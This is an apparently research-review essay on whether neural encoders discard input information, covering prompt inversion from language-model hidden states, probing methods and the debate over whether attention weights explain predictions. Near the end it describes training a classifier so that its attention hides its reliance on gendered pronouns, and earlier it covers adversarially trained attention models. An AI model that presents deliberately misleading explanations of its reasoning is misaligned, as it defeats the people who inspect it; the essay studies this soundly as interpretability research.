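Badger accepts that on any realistic dataset a language model gives each text its own vector. Badger's stricter requirement is that someone can find a way to recover the text from the vector with a fixed amount of computing, about 96 hours on a V100 graphics processor. Nikolaou and colleagues leave open the problem of recovering the text efficiently from only the last state. The theorem and Badger's low scores are therefore compatible.

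Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, show that how much of a prompt can be recovered depends on the form of the information. They trained a network to recover prompts from a model's next-token probabilities. These probabilities normally determine the final hidden state up to a linear transformation, so a single set of them is equivalent to one state. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the injectivity theorem to them. Nazir and colleagues recovered 24.3% of instructions to Llama 2 Chat exactly from one set, and 51.1% when they trained on 32 generation steps and tested on 64. In principle the first step already identifies the prompt, so the later steps helped by presenting the same information in a more readable form.

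Reading hidden states also requires tolerating some error. Let m be the smallest distance between any two states in a set. Von Strauss proves that no two states can merge if each moves by less than m/2, and that larger shifts can merge the closest pair. SIPIT has a similar limit of half the smallest distance between the states of competing tokens.

Ordinary rounding can produce errors of this size. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) ran TinyLlama in two 16-bit number formats and compared the hidden states. They differed by 0.002 at the first layer and by 0.93, or about 1% of the state's length, at the last. In Llama-3.1-8B, the hidden states of the closest pair of texts were 0.62 apart at the last layer. The comparison is rough because the models differ and their vectors have different lengths, but it suggests that someone who recomputes states in the wrong format could confuse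 the closest texts.

Deliberately adding noise can reduce recovery of the input much further. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) trained a network that recovered 94% of GPT-2 prefixes exactly from clean hidden states. It recovered none after Bell added noise that was strongest in the components that least affected GPT-2's predictions.

Bell also compared the directions that separate texts with the directions in which a small change most affects the next-token prediction. In ten language models, the 128 most sensitive directions accounted for about √(128/d) of the distance between neighbouring texts, where d is the number of components. Random directions would account for the same share, which is about 18% when d is 4,096. Texts therefore differ largely in directions where small changes have little effect on the prediction.

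Bell deleted the 128 sensitive directions from a middle layer of Mistral-7B, and the predictions changed by only 0.06 nats. Keeping just those directions and deleting the rest changed the predictions of Mistral-7B and two larger models by 5 to 10 nats, so the models do not simply ignore the other directions. However, Bell estimated the sensitive directions for these models from only 200 texts, and the estimates were not stable when the sample was split in half.

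### Pretraining as lossy compression

In *Learning Is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) describe pretraining as lossy compression, which seems to conflict with injectivity. They estimated the mutual information between the OLMo2 models' hidden states and both the preceding and the following text over the course of training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, information about the following text rose first, and then information about the current input token fell slowly for most of training. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported the same two phases for small networks. The 32-billion-parameter model behaved similarly, but the 1-billion-parameter model never settled into the second phase.

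Their estimate replaces hard clusters with soft ones. They scale each state to length 1 and compare it with random reference points on the unit sphere. A softmax turns the similarities into shares that add up to 1. To estimate the information about a token, they take the entropy of the shares averaged over all states and subtract the average entropy of the shares computed separately for each token. They then average over layers and rescale the result.

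Suppose there are two reference points and two equally common words, "film" and "movie". Early in training, the states for "film" have shares of 0.9 and 0.1, and those for "movie" have 0.1 and 0.9, which gives an estimate of 0.53 bits before rescaling. Later the shares are 0.6 and 0.4 for "film" and 0.4 and 0.6 for "movie", and the estimate falls to 0.03 bits. By this measure the network has lost nearly all the information that distinguishes the two words, although each word still has its own state and a probe could tell them apart every time. "Lost" here means that the states of different words point in less distinct directions on average, relative to how much each word's states vary with context.

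Better models seem to do more of this compression. Across 47 open models, those with less token information tended to score higher on six benchmarks (correlation −0.38). The ratio of information about the following text to information about the input correlated with the scores at 0.52. Models with proportionally more information about short word sequences also did better. A model that moves "film" and "movie" closer together may therefore be using the space to distinguish "the film was" from "to film a".

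Conklin and colleagues call the compression optimal because the models approach the line where the two kinds of information are equal. They note that this line is generally looser than the true bottleneck limit.

### From language models to classifiers

Fine-tuning a language model on a few labels probably leaves it mathematically injective. The cross-entropy of two labels is as smooth as that of a whole vocabulary, and the proof does not depend on the number of training examples. Confirming injectivity would require repeating one step of the proof for the new loss, to show that its gradient steps do not collapse a region of weight space to zero volume. Von Strauss excludes gradient clipping and low-precision updates, both common in fine-tuning, because they can break the guarantee. A similar proof should work for LSTMs, whose sigmoid and tanh functions are also real-analytic.

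The theorem would also give little support to a heat map, because a state that identifies "waste" in this sense also identifies every earlier word in the review.

Pooling the states into one weighted average can create collisions. If a classifier averages plain word embeddings, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" give the same vector for every setting of the weights, so the proof fails because it requires at least one setting that gives different vectors. A contextual encoder usually avoids this because "dog" has different states in the two sentences. *Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) proves a minimum distance between an attention classifier's pooled vectors if the attention weights on informative positions stay above a certain level. But this minimum applies only to texts from different classes. The pooled vectors of two positive reviews, one about a film's plot and one about its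 cast, could be arbitrarily close. Even if these vectors differ, SIPIT can't be applied to them because it needs a separate state for each position.

*Low precision* matters most when it applies to the states themselves. Nikolaou and colleagues reduced the weights of several models to 4 bits and still found no collisions, since a network with coarse weights can produce finely graded states. Von Strauss instead rounded the stored states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This caused no collisions at 8 bits per component, but at 4 bits, 1,713 pairs of texts had identical states, mostly in the deeper layers.

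Von Strauss also derives a safe rounding step, below which no two states can merge. It is m/√d, where m is the smallest distance between states and d is the number of components. For a distance of 0.62 and 4,096 components, the step is about 0.0097. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, numbers between 1 and 2 are 0.0078 apart, just below that limit. If fine-tuning moved the states of reviews with the same label closer together, until the smallest distance was a tenth as large, the safe step would fall to 0.00097 and bfloat16 would no longer guarantee separation. Two states would still merge only if all 4,096 components rounded to the same values.

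## Whether the information removed is the information the task does not need

An encoder that loses token information may lose information the task needs. Suppose every review contains one sentiment word and one noun, each with two equally likely options, so each carries 1 bit. One encoder keeps the sentiment word and drops the noun, and another keeps half a bit about each. Both retain 1 bit out of 2, so a measurement averaged over all words would be the same for both. But a classifier could label the sentiment of every review correctly from the first encoder's states, and of at most 89% of reviews from the second's.

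High accuracy therefore shows that the information the label needs survives somewhere in the network. It doesn't show that the rest is gone.

Tutek and Šnajder's mutual information scores are averages of this kind, though they offer weak evidence of selectivity. On SST, the plain classifier scored 46% as high as the residual model for the most frequent words and 57% as high for the random sample, and the ratio was lower for frequent words in all five datasets. Very frequent words are mostly function words, which are rarely needed to predict these labels. But Voita and colleagues found that the representations of frequent words also change more between layers in networks trained without labels, so the difference may be unrelated to the task.

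### Properties that vary independently of the label

A better test is to vary several properties of the input independently, train a network on one of them and try to recover the others. Hermann and Lampinen did this in *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), using images that each showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained two image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to classify a single property. They then trained linear probes on the upper layers to decode all three properties, and did the same with untrained networks.

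All three properties could be recovered above chance from the untrained network. Training made the target property easier to recover, unless its score was already perfect, and made the other two harder to recover, though they stayed above chance. The discarding hypothesis predicts this pattern, and the comparison includes an untrained control, which Tutek and Šnajder's table lacks.

However, training suppressed information the network did not rely on, even when the task could have used it. When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, the networks favoured colour, and in two AlexNet layers shape became harder to recover than before training. A review classifier might likewise suppress "waste" if "dreadful" always accompanied it.

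In a second experiment, Hermann and Lampinen trained small networks on strings of 32 binary digits. Each string had an easy property, which could be read linearly from the first 16 digits, and a hard one, which depended on whether two digits in the second half differed. The hard property matched the label 90% of the time, but the networks relied more on the easy one even when it matched only 80% of the time. Whenever the networks did not use the hard property, it became difficult to recover, and nonlinear probes trained on 2,048 examples did little better than linear ones.

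Probes did recover single digits with about 80% accuracy, even from a half that did not help to predict the label. If a probe gets each of two digits right 80% of the time, independently, it gets the comparison between them right only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. So the networks may never have computed the hard property, rather than computing it and then discarding it. Token identity is more like a single digit, because it is already in the input.

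In one setting, information about the easy property did decline during training. That property matched the label 65% of the time, and the hard one matched it 90% of the time. On average over five runs, the networks learned the easy property first, then relied on it less as they learned the hard one, and the easy property became harder to recover, though recovery stayed above chance.

Interference between features could produce such a decline. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, found that a feature's contribution to its own output in a small autoencoder can weaken when only the other outputs are trained. More flexible predictors could still detect traces of the feature inside the network.

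### Making a property useless for the label

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) ran a comparable test on text in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They extracted the sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense from MNLI's 392,702 training pairs, which are labelled for implication or contradiction. Tense can't help predict the label in this subset, because it never changes. They trained one set of encoders on the subset and another on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs, then probed both sets for tense. They repeated the test for whether the subject was singular or plural, and again for the object.

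The table shows probe accuracy in percent for two bidirectional LSTMs, where guessing would score 50%. The first averages its hidden states, so it is equivalent to an attention classifier's encoder with equal attention weights.

| Encoder and training data | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of states, ordinary | 82.9 | 79.5 | 76.1 |
| Average of states, property constant | 82.8 | 78.8 | 75.5 |
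| Last state, ordinary | 80.4 | 81.5 | 72.7 |
| Last state, property constant | 78.4 | 78.9 | 72.8 |

Across four encoders and three properties, making the property useless for the task lowered the probes' scores by at most 2.6 points. Much of what the probes recovered came from pretrained word embeddings. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings on the full data, the averaging LSTM's score for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even with random embeddings, making the property useless changed the scores little.

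This is good evidence that a network can keep information that doesn't help it predict its labels, but it is a weak test of whether training removes distracting information, because a property that never varies can't distract. An encoder trained only on past-tense verbs makes no errors by confusing past with present, so merging the two would not reduce the loss. In film reviews, by contrast, the use of "film" and "plot" varies all the time.

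Their synthetic experiment comes closer. An LSTM had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a "c" at a random later position in half of the strings. Probes detected the "c" well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. The probes did worse on LSTMs with fewer hidden units, even though those LSTMs performed the task equally well. The width of the state therefore affects how much irrelevant information survives, as the argument about limited width suggests. These scores do not show whether training had reduced the information, since probes might score even higher on an untrained LSTM.

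Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, searched the last hidden layer of several networks for information the networks were not trained to predict. Two of the networks were convolutional text classifiers, one predicting a Twitter user's age from a tweet and the other predicting a Yelp review's score. A probe on the last hidden layer identified the tweet's author among 151 users 38.5% of the time, compared with 6.9% for always guessing the most common author. For Yelp, it identified the reviewer among 137 users 33.1% of the time, compared with 15.9% for the same baseline.

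Song and Shmatikov's description of such attributes as statistically unrelated to the labels is doubtful for Twitter. Each user has one age, so recognising the author can help predict the label. The same objection applies to their face classifier, which predicted gender and also revealed identity. Yelp is a fairer test because one person gives many different scores, although some reviewers are presumably more generous than others.

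They also tried to remove the author's identity by training the Yelp encoder against a second network that guessed the author. Recovery of the author's identity fell only from 33.1% to 27.3%, and it rose to 31.4% when they trained another network to convert the censored states into a more readable form. If this much remains after training an encoder to hide an attribute, training that simply doesn't reward keeping the attribute seems unlikely to erase it.

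### A task set by a question

Fedzechkina and colleagues at Apple traced irrelevant information to the output of three vision-language models (Qwen3-VL-8B, Llama-3.2-11B and LLaVA-7B), which answer questions about images. They used 2,400 computer-generated scenes, each with three to ten objects of different shapes, sizes, materials and colours. For each scene, they asked whether it contained a certain object, such as a grey rubber cube, and requested a one-word answer. Blurring the images or adding noise often changed the answer from "yes" to "no".

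They used linear probes to try to recover the noise, the properties of the object in question, and those of the other objects. They probed the hidden states, the final scores the model gives to possible next tokens, and projections from the intermediate layers. For the projections, they used a tuned lens, a trained map that converts each layer's state into an estimate of the final scores, and kept only the estimates for "yes" and "no".

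The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-11B. L is the number of layers, between 33 and 41 in these models. The columns for noise level and other objects give errors, so lower is better, and the rest give accuracies.

| Probe's input | Noise level | Noise type | Target colour | Target size | Number of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
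| Best hidden layer | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| "Yes" and "no" projections, all layers | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 1.32 |
| Top 2 final scores | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 1.78 |
| Top 2L final scores | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 1.18 |
| Top 15L final scores | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

The hidden states contain much that the question did not ask for. For the other objects' colours, sizes, shapes and materials, recovery accuracy for Llama ranged from 0.56 to 0.85, where guessing gives 0.50. Fedzechkina and colleagues overstate these results when they describe recovery as near-perfect for almost every property.

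The top two scores, normally those for "yes" and "no", contain almost nothing about colour or size. They contain some information about noise, which affects the answer, but less than the paper's prose suggests. An error of 0.77 means the probe explained about 23% of the variation in noise level, and for Qwen the accuracy on noise type was only 0.37. This makes sense because heavy noise over an obvious object and light noise over a less obvious one can produce the same pair of scores.

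Any reduction from thousands of components to two numbers loses information, so this last loss of information doesn't show that the network filtered out colour. The other final scores indicate that it had not. They are nearly linear functions of the last hidden state, and a few hundred of them predicted the target's colour as accurately as the best hidden layer did. So the colour information reached the output layer, but the scores for "yes" and "no" barely depended on it.

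Some selection occurred before that point. Properties mentioned in the question were easier to recover from the top scores than unmentioned ones. This comparison is partly confounded, because a probe can recover a mentioned colour from the question alone.

*Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) reports a similar leak in text, from language models' summaries of patient records. A simple classifier that used only the words and word pairs in the summaries predicted patients' recorded race more accurately than the 20% expected by chance among five groups. However, a summary has far more room for incidental information than a label does.

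A question in a prompt also influences a network much less than a training objective does. It changes only the input, while the weights come from training on many kinds of question. An attention classifier is trained on the same question for every text, and this training adjusts the encoder to reduce errors on that question. The Apple results therefore show that a network can answer a narrow question without discarding the rest of its input. One could test the effect of training on that question by fine-tuning the same models on it alone and running the probes again. The nearest evidence so far is the small loss of information about prepositions that Zhou and Srikumar measured after fine-tuning BERT.

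### Encoded and used

A property is *encoded* if a probe can recover it from the hidden states, and *used* if the prediction depends on it. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues test whether a property is used by removing it and checking whether the prediction changes. They train a linear classifier to recognise the property, then delete from every hidden state the directions the classifier relies on. They repeat this with new classifiers until none does better than guessing the most common value. They then run the rest of the network on the altered states.

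Deleting any directions can damage a network, so as a control Elazar and colleagues delete the same number of randomly chosen directions. Deleting the property's directions may also remove other information, so in a second control they add the correct value of the property back to the states, retrain the output layer and check whether performance recovers.

They applied the method to BERT's last layer, where the task was to predict the word at each position. BERT got about 94% of the words right before any deletion, because they were visible in the input.

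| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common value | Words correct after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are clearly encoded in BERT, but removing them did no harm, so its last step does not use them. This result covers only the part of the network after the deletion, and an earlier layer may still use phrase boundaries.

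The original procedure was too destructive for properties with many classes. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer reran it on three properties, and for two of them random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion. They then used more precise methods that delete only about one direction per class. One of these, mean projection, deletes the directions along which the classes' average states differ. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech this way reduced word accuracy from 94.1% to 86.9%, while random deletion left it at 94.1%. So BERT does use parts of speech, but much less than the first figures implied. All these methods remove only information that a linear classifier can find, so a later layer might still use information encoded nonlinearly.

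Larger models also encode more information than they use. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that predicts whether Gemma-2-9B will answer "true" or "false" to a factual statement when instructed to answer incorrectly. They split the hidden states into 16,384 features and ranked them twice, by how closely they aligned with the probe and by how strongly they affected the answer. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists. Deleting features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on the number deleted. Deleting the same number of features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe changed 6%, and deleting random features changed 1%.

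A model can also keep encoding information while using it less. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) followed two Pythia language models through pretraining. They measured how well probes recovered 12 properties and how much of the loss gradient lay in the directions that encoded each one. For parts of speech and categories of noun, the gradient's share in those directions peaked early and then fell, while the probes' scores usually kept rising. The share stayed above its baseline, so the loss still depended on these properties.

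The same approach would work on an attention classifier. One could delete the directions that separate "film" from "movie" in every hidden state and check whether any label changes. If a probe could tell the two words apart before the deletion and the labels stayed the same after it, that would show that the classifier had kept the distinction without using it.

### Where the selection occurs

An attention classifier can lose a distinction in its encoder, in the weighted average or in the output layer. Only the encoder can discard the distinction, because the other two leave the hidden states unchanged and can only ignore it.

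Encoders seem to select more mildly, though the selection grows stronger with depth. In Hermann and Lampinen's AlexNet, the irrelevant properties became harder to recover from layer to layer. Part of this decline comes from the architecture, since it also occurred in an untrained network. Song and Shmatikov could still identify authors one step before the output.

Recurrent encoders with gates could select information earlier, as each word arrives. For example, *Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models* (2024) found that a GRU trained on several visual memory tasks represented properties irrelevant to the current task well when an object appeared, but less distinctly than relevant ones. Keeping all the properties was useful because each mattered for some of the tasks, but this reason doesn't apply to a classifier with a single task.

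These networks therefore mostly ignore information they don't need rather than discard it. Training suppresses irrelevant properties in their hidden layers, making them harder to read but rarely removing them. Narrow encoders, and LSTMs trained from scratch on a single set of labels, may still discard unneeded information. Repeating Tutek and Šnajder's measurement separately for words that predict the label and words that don't, in trained and untrained LSTMs, could settle the question for LSTMs. If they discard selectively, training would lower the scores of words that don't predict the label and leave the scores of words that do largely intact.

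## Why attention weights can be swapped without changing the prediction

Very different attention weights can produce the same prediction because the output layer is linear. Tutek and Šnajder demonstrate this by rewriting the score for the whole text. The weights add up to 1, so it makes no difference whether the classifier averages the hidden states first or scores each state separately and then averages the scores:

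w · s + b′ = Σ α_t (w · h_t + b′) = Σ α_t z_t

Here z_t, the token score, is the score the text would get if the hidden state at position t received all the attention. A positive token score favours the positive label, a negative one favours the negative label, and 0 favours neither. The sigmoid function turns the average into a probability.

The two example texts have three words each. In both, the middle word has a weight of 0.8 and the other two have 0.1 each. The last column shows the result of swapping the weights of the first and middle words.

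| Token scores | Probability with weights (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | Probability with weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 2.2, 1.9 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 0, 2.7, −0.1 | 0.90 | 0.56 |

Both texts start with the same heat map and the same prediction. An average always lies within the range of the values being averaged, so changing the weights can only move the first text's probability between 0.87 and 0.90. The second text's probability can be anywhere from 0.48 to 0.94, and its prediction depends on the high weight of the middle word.

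Token scores don't even have to be similar if the classifier is confident. Scores of 5, 8 and 12 all give probabilities above 0.99, so swapping attention weights among tokens with those scores would barely change the output.

### Permuted and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace tested how much the attention weights matter by changing them in trained classifiers while keeping the hidden states fixed. First they shuffled each text's weights at random 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. For the review that calls a film a waste of time, the median change in probability was 0.006. In every dataset they found texts in which one word had a large weight but shuffling the weights changed the prediction little.

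They then searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals but change the predicted probability by no more than 0.01. They measured the difference by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when the two sets of weights fall on entirely different words. For a large share of texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to this maximum.

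Hospital records that the classifier labelled as diabetic were an exception, because changing their attention weights did change the predictions. Jain and Wallace attributed this to a few words that identify diabetes with high precision. Like the second text in the table, these records have a few high token scores and many low ones. Tutek and Šnajder found a more extreme effect on this dataset, where every change they made to the weights reduced the F1 score to 0.

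Jain and Wallace also compared the attention weights with gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each word. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. On the classification tasks, the average τ was between 0.08 and 0.47 for bidirectional LSTMs, and between 0.65 and 0.81 for a simple encoder that processes each word separately. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that many irrelevant words with tiny weights can add noise to τ, but the same noise should have affected the simple encoder. They suspected that the LSTM caused the low agreement, because its hidden states can depend on every word in the text.

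### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, argued that attention weights can be an explanation without being the only one, and found it unsurprising that alternative weights exist. A binary classifier combines the 179 token scores of an average IMDB review into a single number. New weights only have to sum to 1 and keep that number unchanged. These are two equations in 179 unknowns, so the weights can still vary in 177 directions.

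However, the many alternative sets of weights may all give similar heat maps. With token scores of 0, 2.7 and −0.1, a total score of 2.15 requires a weight of about 0.80 on the middle word, however the other two share the rest. Attention can shift almost entirely to words that originally had little weight only if those words can produce nearly the same prediction on their own. Jain and Wallace's adversarial search therefore gives some information about the token scores.

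Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that Jain and Wallace had separated the weights from the network that computes them and chosen new weights for each text independently. A trained model might never produce such weights, so Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete adversarial models, with a loss that penalized changes in the original model's predictions and rewarded changes in its attention. On IMDB, the weights of one of these models diverged from the original weights by 0.615 on average, out of a possible 0.69, while its probabilities differed by only 0.022 on average. Its F1 score was 0.905, against 0.902 for the original. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention weights are easy to manipulate, though less so than the search on individual texts had suggested.

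They also tested whether the weights identify useful words by taking the weights from a trained LSTM and using them in a network that processes each word without context. The table shows this network's F1 scores with weights from four sources.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the context-free network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
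| Ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The ordinary LSTM's weights worked better than those the context-free network learned, so they are not arbitrary. They tend to be higher on words that help predict the label. This is weaker evidence that they are faithful, because an informative word can get a high weight even if the LSTM would make the same prediction without it.

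In the last row, the context-free network scored only 0.700 on IMDB with the adversarial LSTM's weights, well below its score with equal weights. The adversarial LSTM itself scored 0.905 with those weights, so its states at the highly weighted positions must have contained information about the label that the words at those positions did not provide. The gap was similar on SST, where the adversarial LSTM scored 0.815 and the context-free network 0.592. It almost vanished on the anemia records, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute partly to a few indicative words that are hard to avoid.

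Attention often adds little to these classifiers. Fixing the LSTM's attention weights at equal values throughout training lowered F1 only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both datasets, reasoning that attention can't explain a prediction that doesn't need it. This is reasonable for their purposes, but someone who trains an attention classifier on news articles will still get a heat map, which won't show that the weights were unnecessary.

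### Erasing the most highly weighted states

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested only whether the weights rank the hidden states correctly, whatever those states contain. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Their datasets had five or ten classes, such as star ratings or question topics.

One group of models computed attention over sentences, and the average text had between 4 and 16 of them. Removing the sentence with the highest weight changed the predicted class in only 9% to 14% of texts. Removing it usually had more effect than removing a random sentence, so the weights carried some information about importance. But even when the two sentences' weights differed by 0.4, the difference in effect was often close to zero.

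Serrano and Smith then removed states one after another, starting with the highest attention weight, until the prediction changed. With a good ranking, a few removals would be enough. They compared the attention ranking with a ranking by gradient, which measures how strongly the decision responds to each weight. In every model with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. In models with attention over individual words and a recurrent encoder, changing the prediction often required removing a large fraction of a text's states, even though most texts had dozens or hundreds of words. Much of the evidence for the prediction was therefore in states that a heat map would show as almost blank.

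### Tasks with a second text

Shuffling attention weights hurts performance much more on some tasks than on others. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) shuffled the weights of models for classification, for tasks with two texts, and for translation. Accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points on AG News, 1.7 on SST and 5.1 on IMDB. On SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence implies another, it fell by 41.0 points from 75.7%. On questions about CNN articles, it fell by 54.8 points from 63.4%.

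Vashishth and colleagues explain the contrast by arguing that attention over a single text is a gate, which scales each hidden state according to that state's own content. In tasks with two texts, the weight also depends on the other text. They conclude that weights in single-text tasks don't reflect the reasons for a prediction. But calling the weights gates doesn't explain why changing them has so little effect, since shuffling an LSTM's forget gates would presumably ruin its memory.

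A simpler explanation is that in their two-text models, the second text affects the output only through the attention weights. The output layer receives a weighted average of the first text's hidden states, so shuffling the weights destroys all the information about the second text. When Vashishth and colleagues trained the SNLI model with equal weights, its accuracy was 33.9%, about what guessing among three labels would give. The weights matter less in a single-text classifier because each hidden state can already contain enough information to classify the whole text.

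Their human evaluation fits this account. Annotators judged whether the three most highly weighted words were relevant to the prediction. When the weights were shuffled, they found the words relevant in only 12% of IMDB reviews, yet the model still classified 84% of the reviews correctly, compared with 91% in the sample with the original weights. On bAbI, a set of simple questions about short stories, the model answered 98% of the questions correctly with the original weights and 24% with shuffled ones.

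### Similar hidden states

Mohankumar and colleagues proposed that shuffling attention weights has little effect because an LSTM's hidden states resemble each other, so every weighted average of them is much the same. Across their datasets, the average conicity of LSTM states was between 0.43 and 0.77, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors pointing in random directions.

The random baseline falls as the text gets longer. For T random vectors in a space with many dimensions, conicity is about 1/√T, because each vector is part of the average it is compared with. This gives 0.23 for 19 words and 0.02 for 2,000, close to the values that Mohankumar and colleagues report for SST and the hospital records. The LSTM's states are clearly more alike than random vectors at every length.

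But the vectors are not nearly identical. If they have equal lengths, conicity in a long text is roughly the square root of the average cosine similarity between pairs. The conicity of 0.69 on IMDB then corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.47, or an angle of about 62 degrees, and the conicity of 0.46 on the anemia records corresponds to an average cosine of only 0.21.

Conicity also takes all directions into account, but the prediction depends only on the direction of the output layer's vector w. Suppose w is (0, 1) and two states are (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their conicity is 0.95, but their token scores are 1 and −1, so swapping their weights can reverse the prediction. If w is (1, 1) and the states are (2, 0) and (0, 2), the states are at right angles, but both token scores are 2, so the weights don't affect the prediction. Mohankumar and colleagues call high conicity one potential reason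 for unfaithful weights. In their question-answering models, conicity was between 0.43 and 0.56, yet removing the most highly weighted states changed the answers quickly.

They also found that punctuation received 28.6% of the attention on Yelp, 34.0% on Amazon reviews and 23.0% on pairs of Quora questions, though it made up only 10.5% of the Amazon tokens and 11.6% of the Quora tokens. They suggest that the states at these positions summarise the context instead of representing a comma or a full stop.

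In another test, they trained a generator to pick a small set of words from which the classifier could predict the label almost as accurately as from the full text. On Yelp, these words made up 17.3% of the text and received 43.8% of the attention. The other 56.2% went to words the classifier could largely do without.

### Predictions from single tokens

Tutek and Šnajder measured the token scores directly and turned each one into a probability. In one example from SST, most positions in the ordinary classifier, including those with neutral words, gave nearly the same probability as the whole sentence.

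The table shows the average single-token probability over texts that the classifier labelled correctly, for models with additive attention. A value of 0.5 would mean that the average token favours neither label. The last two columns give the classifier's F1 score in percent and how many points it lost when its attention weights were shuffled.

| Dataset | Words per text | Single-token probability | F1 | Loss from shuffling |
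|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 31 | 0.887 | 95.9 | 3.9 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 164 | 0.811 | 90.9 | 14.1 |
| SST | 17 | 0.712 | 84.2 | 5.0 |
| IMDB | 234 | 0.625 | 88.3 | 13.4 |
| Anemia | 1,927 | 0.568 | 92.4 | 22.4 |

On AG News, an average of 0.887 is possible only if at least 77% of the tokens predict the correct label on their own, because the others can contribute at most 0.5 each. Most positions are therefore interchangeable for predicting the label. The same calculation gives minimums of only 62% on 20 Newsgroups, 42% on SST, 25% on IMDB and 14% on the anemia records. The actual shares may be much higher, but the averages alone don't show that most tokens predict the label in the last three datasets.

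Shuffling the weights lowered the score by a large 22.4 points on the anemia records, where single tokens were least able to predict the label. Length probably matters too. A random shuffle has a fair chance of leaving some weight on an informative word in a 17-word sentence, but it usually moves the weight to irrelevant words in a 1,927-word record.

Tutek and Šnajder think this happens because the model has no word-level objective, which lets the encoder drop words and lets information leak between hidden states. Their data offer some support for a link between losing words and agreement among the token scores. 20 Newsgroups and AG News have the lowest mutual information scores and the highest single-token probabilities, while the anemia records have the highest mutual information scores and the lowest single-token probabilities. But there are only five datasets, and they also differ in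 length and topic, so this comparison can't show that losing words causes the agreement. Context could both raise the single-token probability and lower the mutual information estimate, even if every word were still recoverable.

### Context leakage without lost words

Token scores can agree even if the encoder discards nothing. Suppose every hidden state has two parts. One encodes the classification of the whole text and is the same at every position, and the other identifies the word at that position. If the output layer uses only the first part, all the token scores are equal and the attention weights have no effect on the prediction, yet a probe could still recover every word from the second part.

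Whether attention weights can be swapped without changing the prediction depends on how widely information about the label has spread across the token representations, not on how many words can still be recovered from them. Suppose an encoder reduces each word to a sentiment score, −4 for "dreadful" and 0 for "film", "plot" and "the". Most words can't be recovered from their scores, but moving the weight from "dreadful" to "film" still changes the prediction.

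Serrano and Smith's comparison of encoders is good evidence that information from a word does spread to other positions. They trained models with attention over words on the same texts and labels, using a recurrent encoder that reads the whole text, a convolutional encoder that sees only two neighbours on each side, or no encoder. Accuracy was fairly close, at 75.5%, 73.1% and 72.3% respectively on the Yahoo topics. But predictions changed after far fewer attention weights were removed with the convolutional encoder than with the recurrent one, and after fewer still with no encoder. The recurrent network had apparently spread the evidence from a few words over many positions.

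Adding layers has a similar effect. When Tutek and Šnajder increased the number of LSTM layers from one to three, the loss from shuffling fell from 13.4 to 1.4 points on IMDB and from 5.0 to 0.7 on SST. They regard these results as preliminary, but each extra layer can mix more context into every state.

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed how far leakage can go when training encourages it. They chose a set of forbidden words and added a penalty to the loss:

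penalty = −λ log(1 − A)

A is the total attention on the forbidden words, so the penalty is 0 when they get no attention and grows without limit as A approaches 1. One task was to label biographies as male or female, and the labels depended entirely on the pronouns. An LSTM classifier gave the pronouns 96.8% of its attention without the penalty and almost none with it, while its accuracy stayed at 100%.

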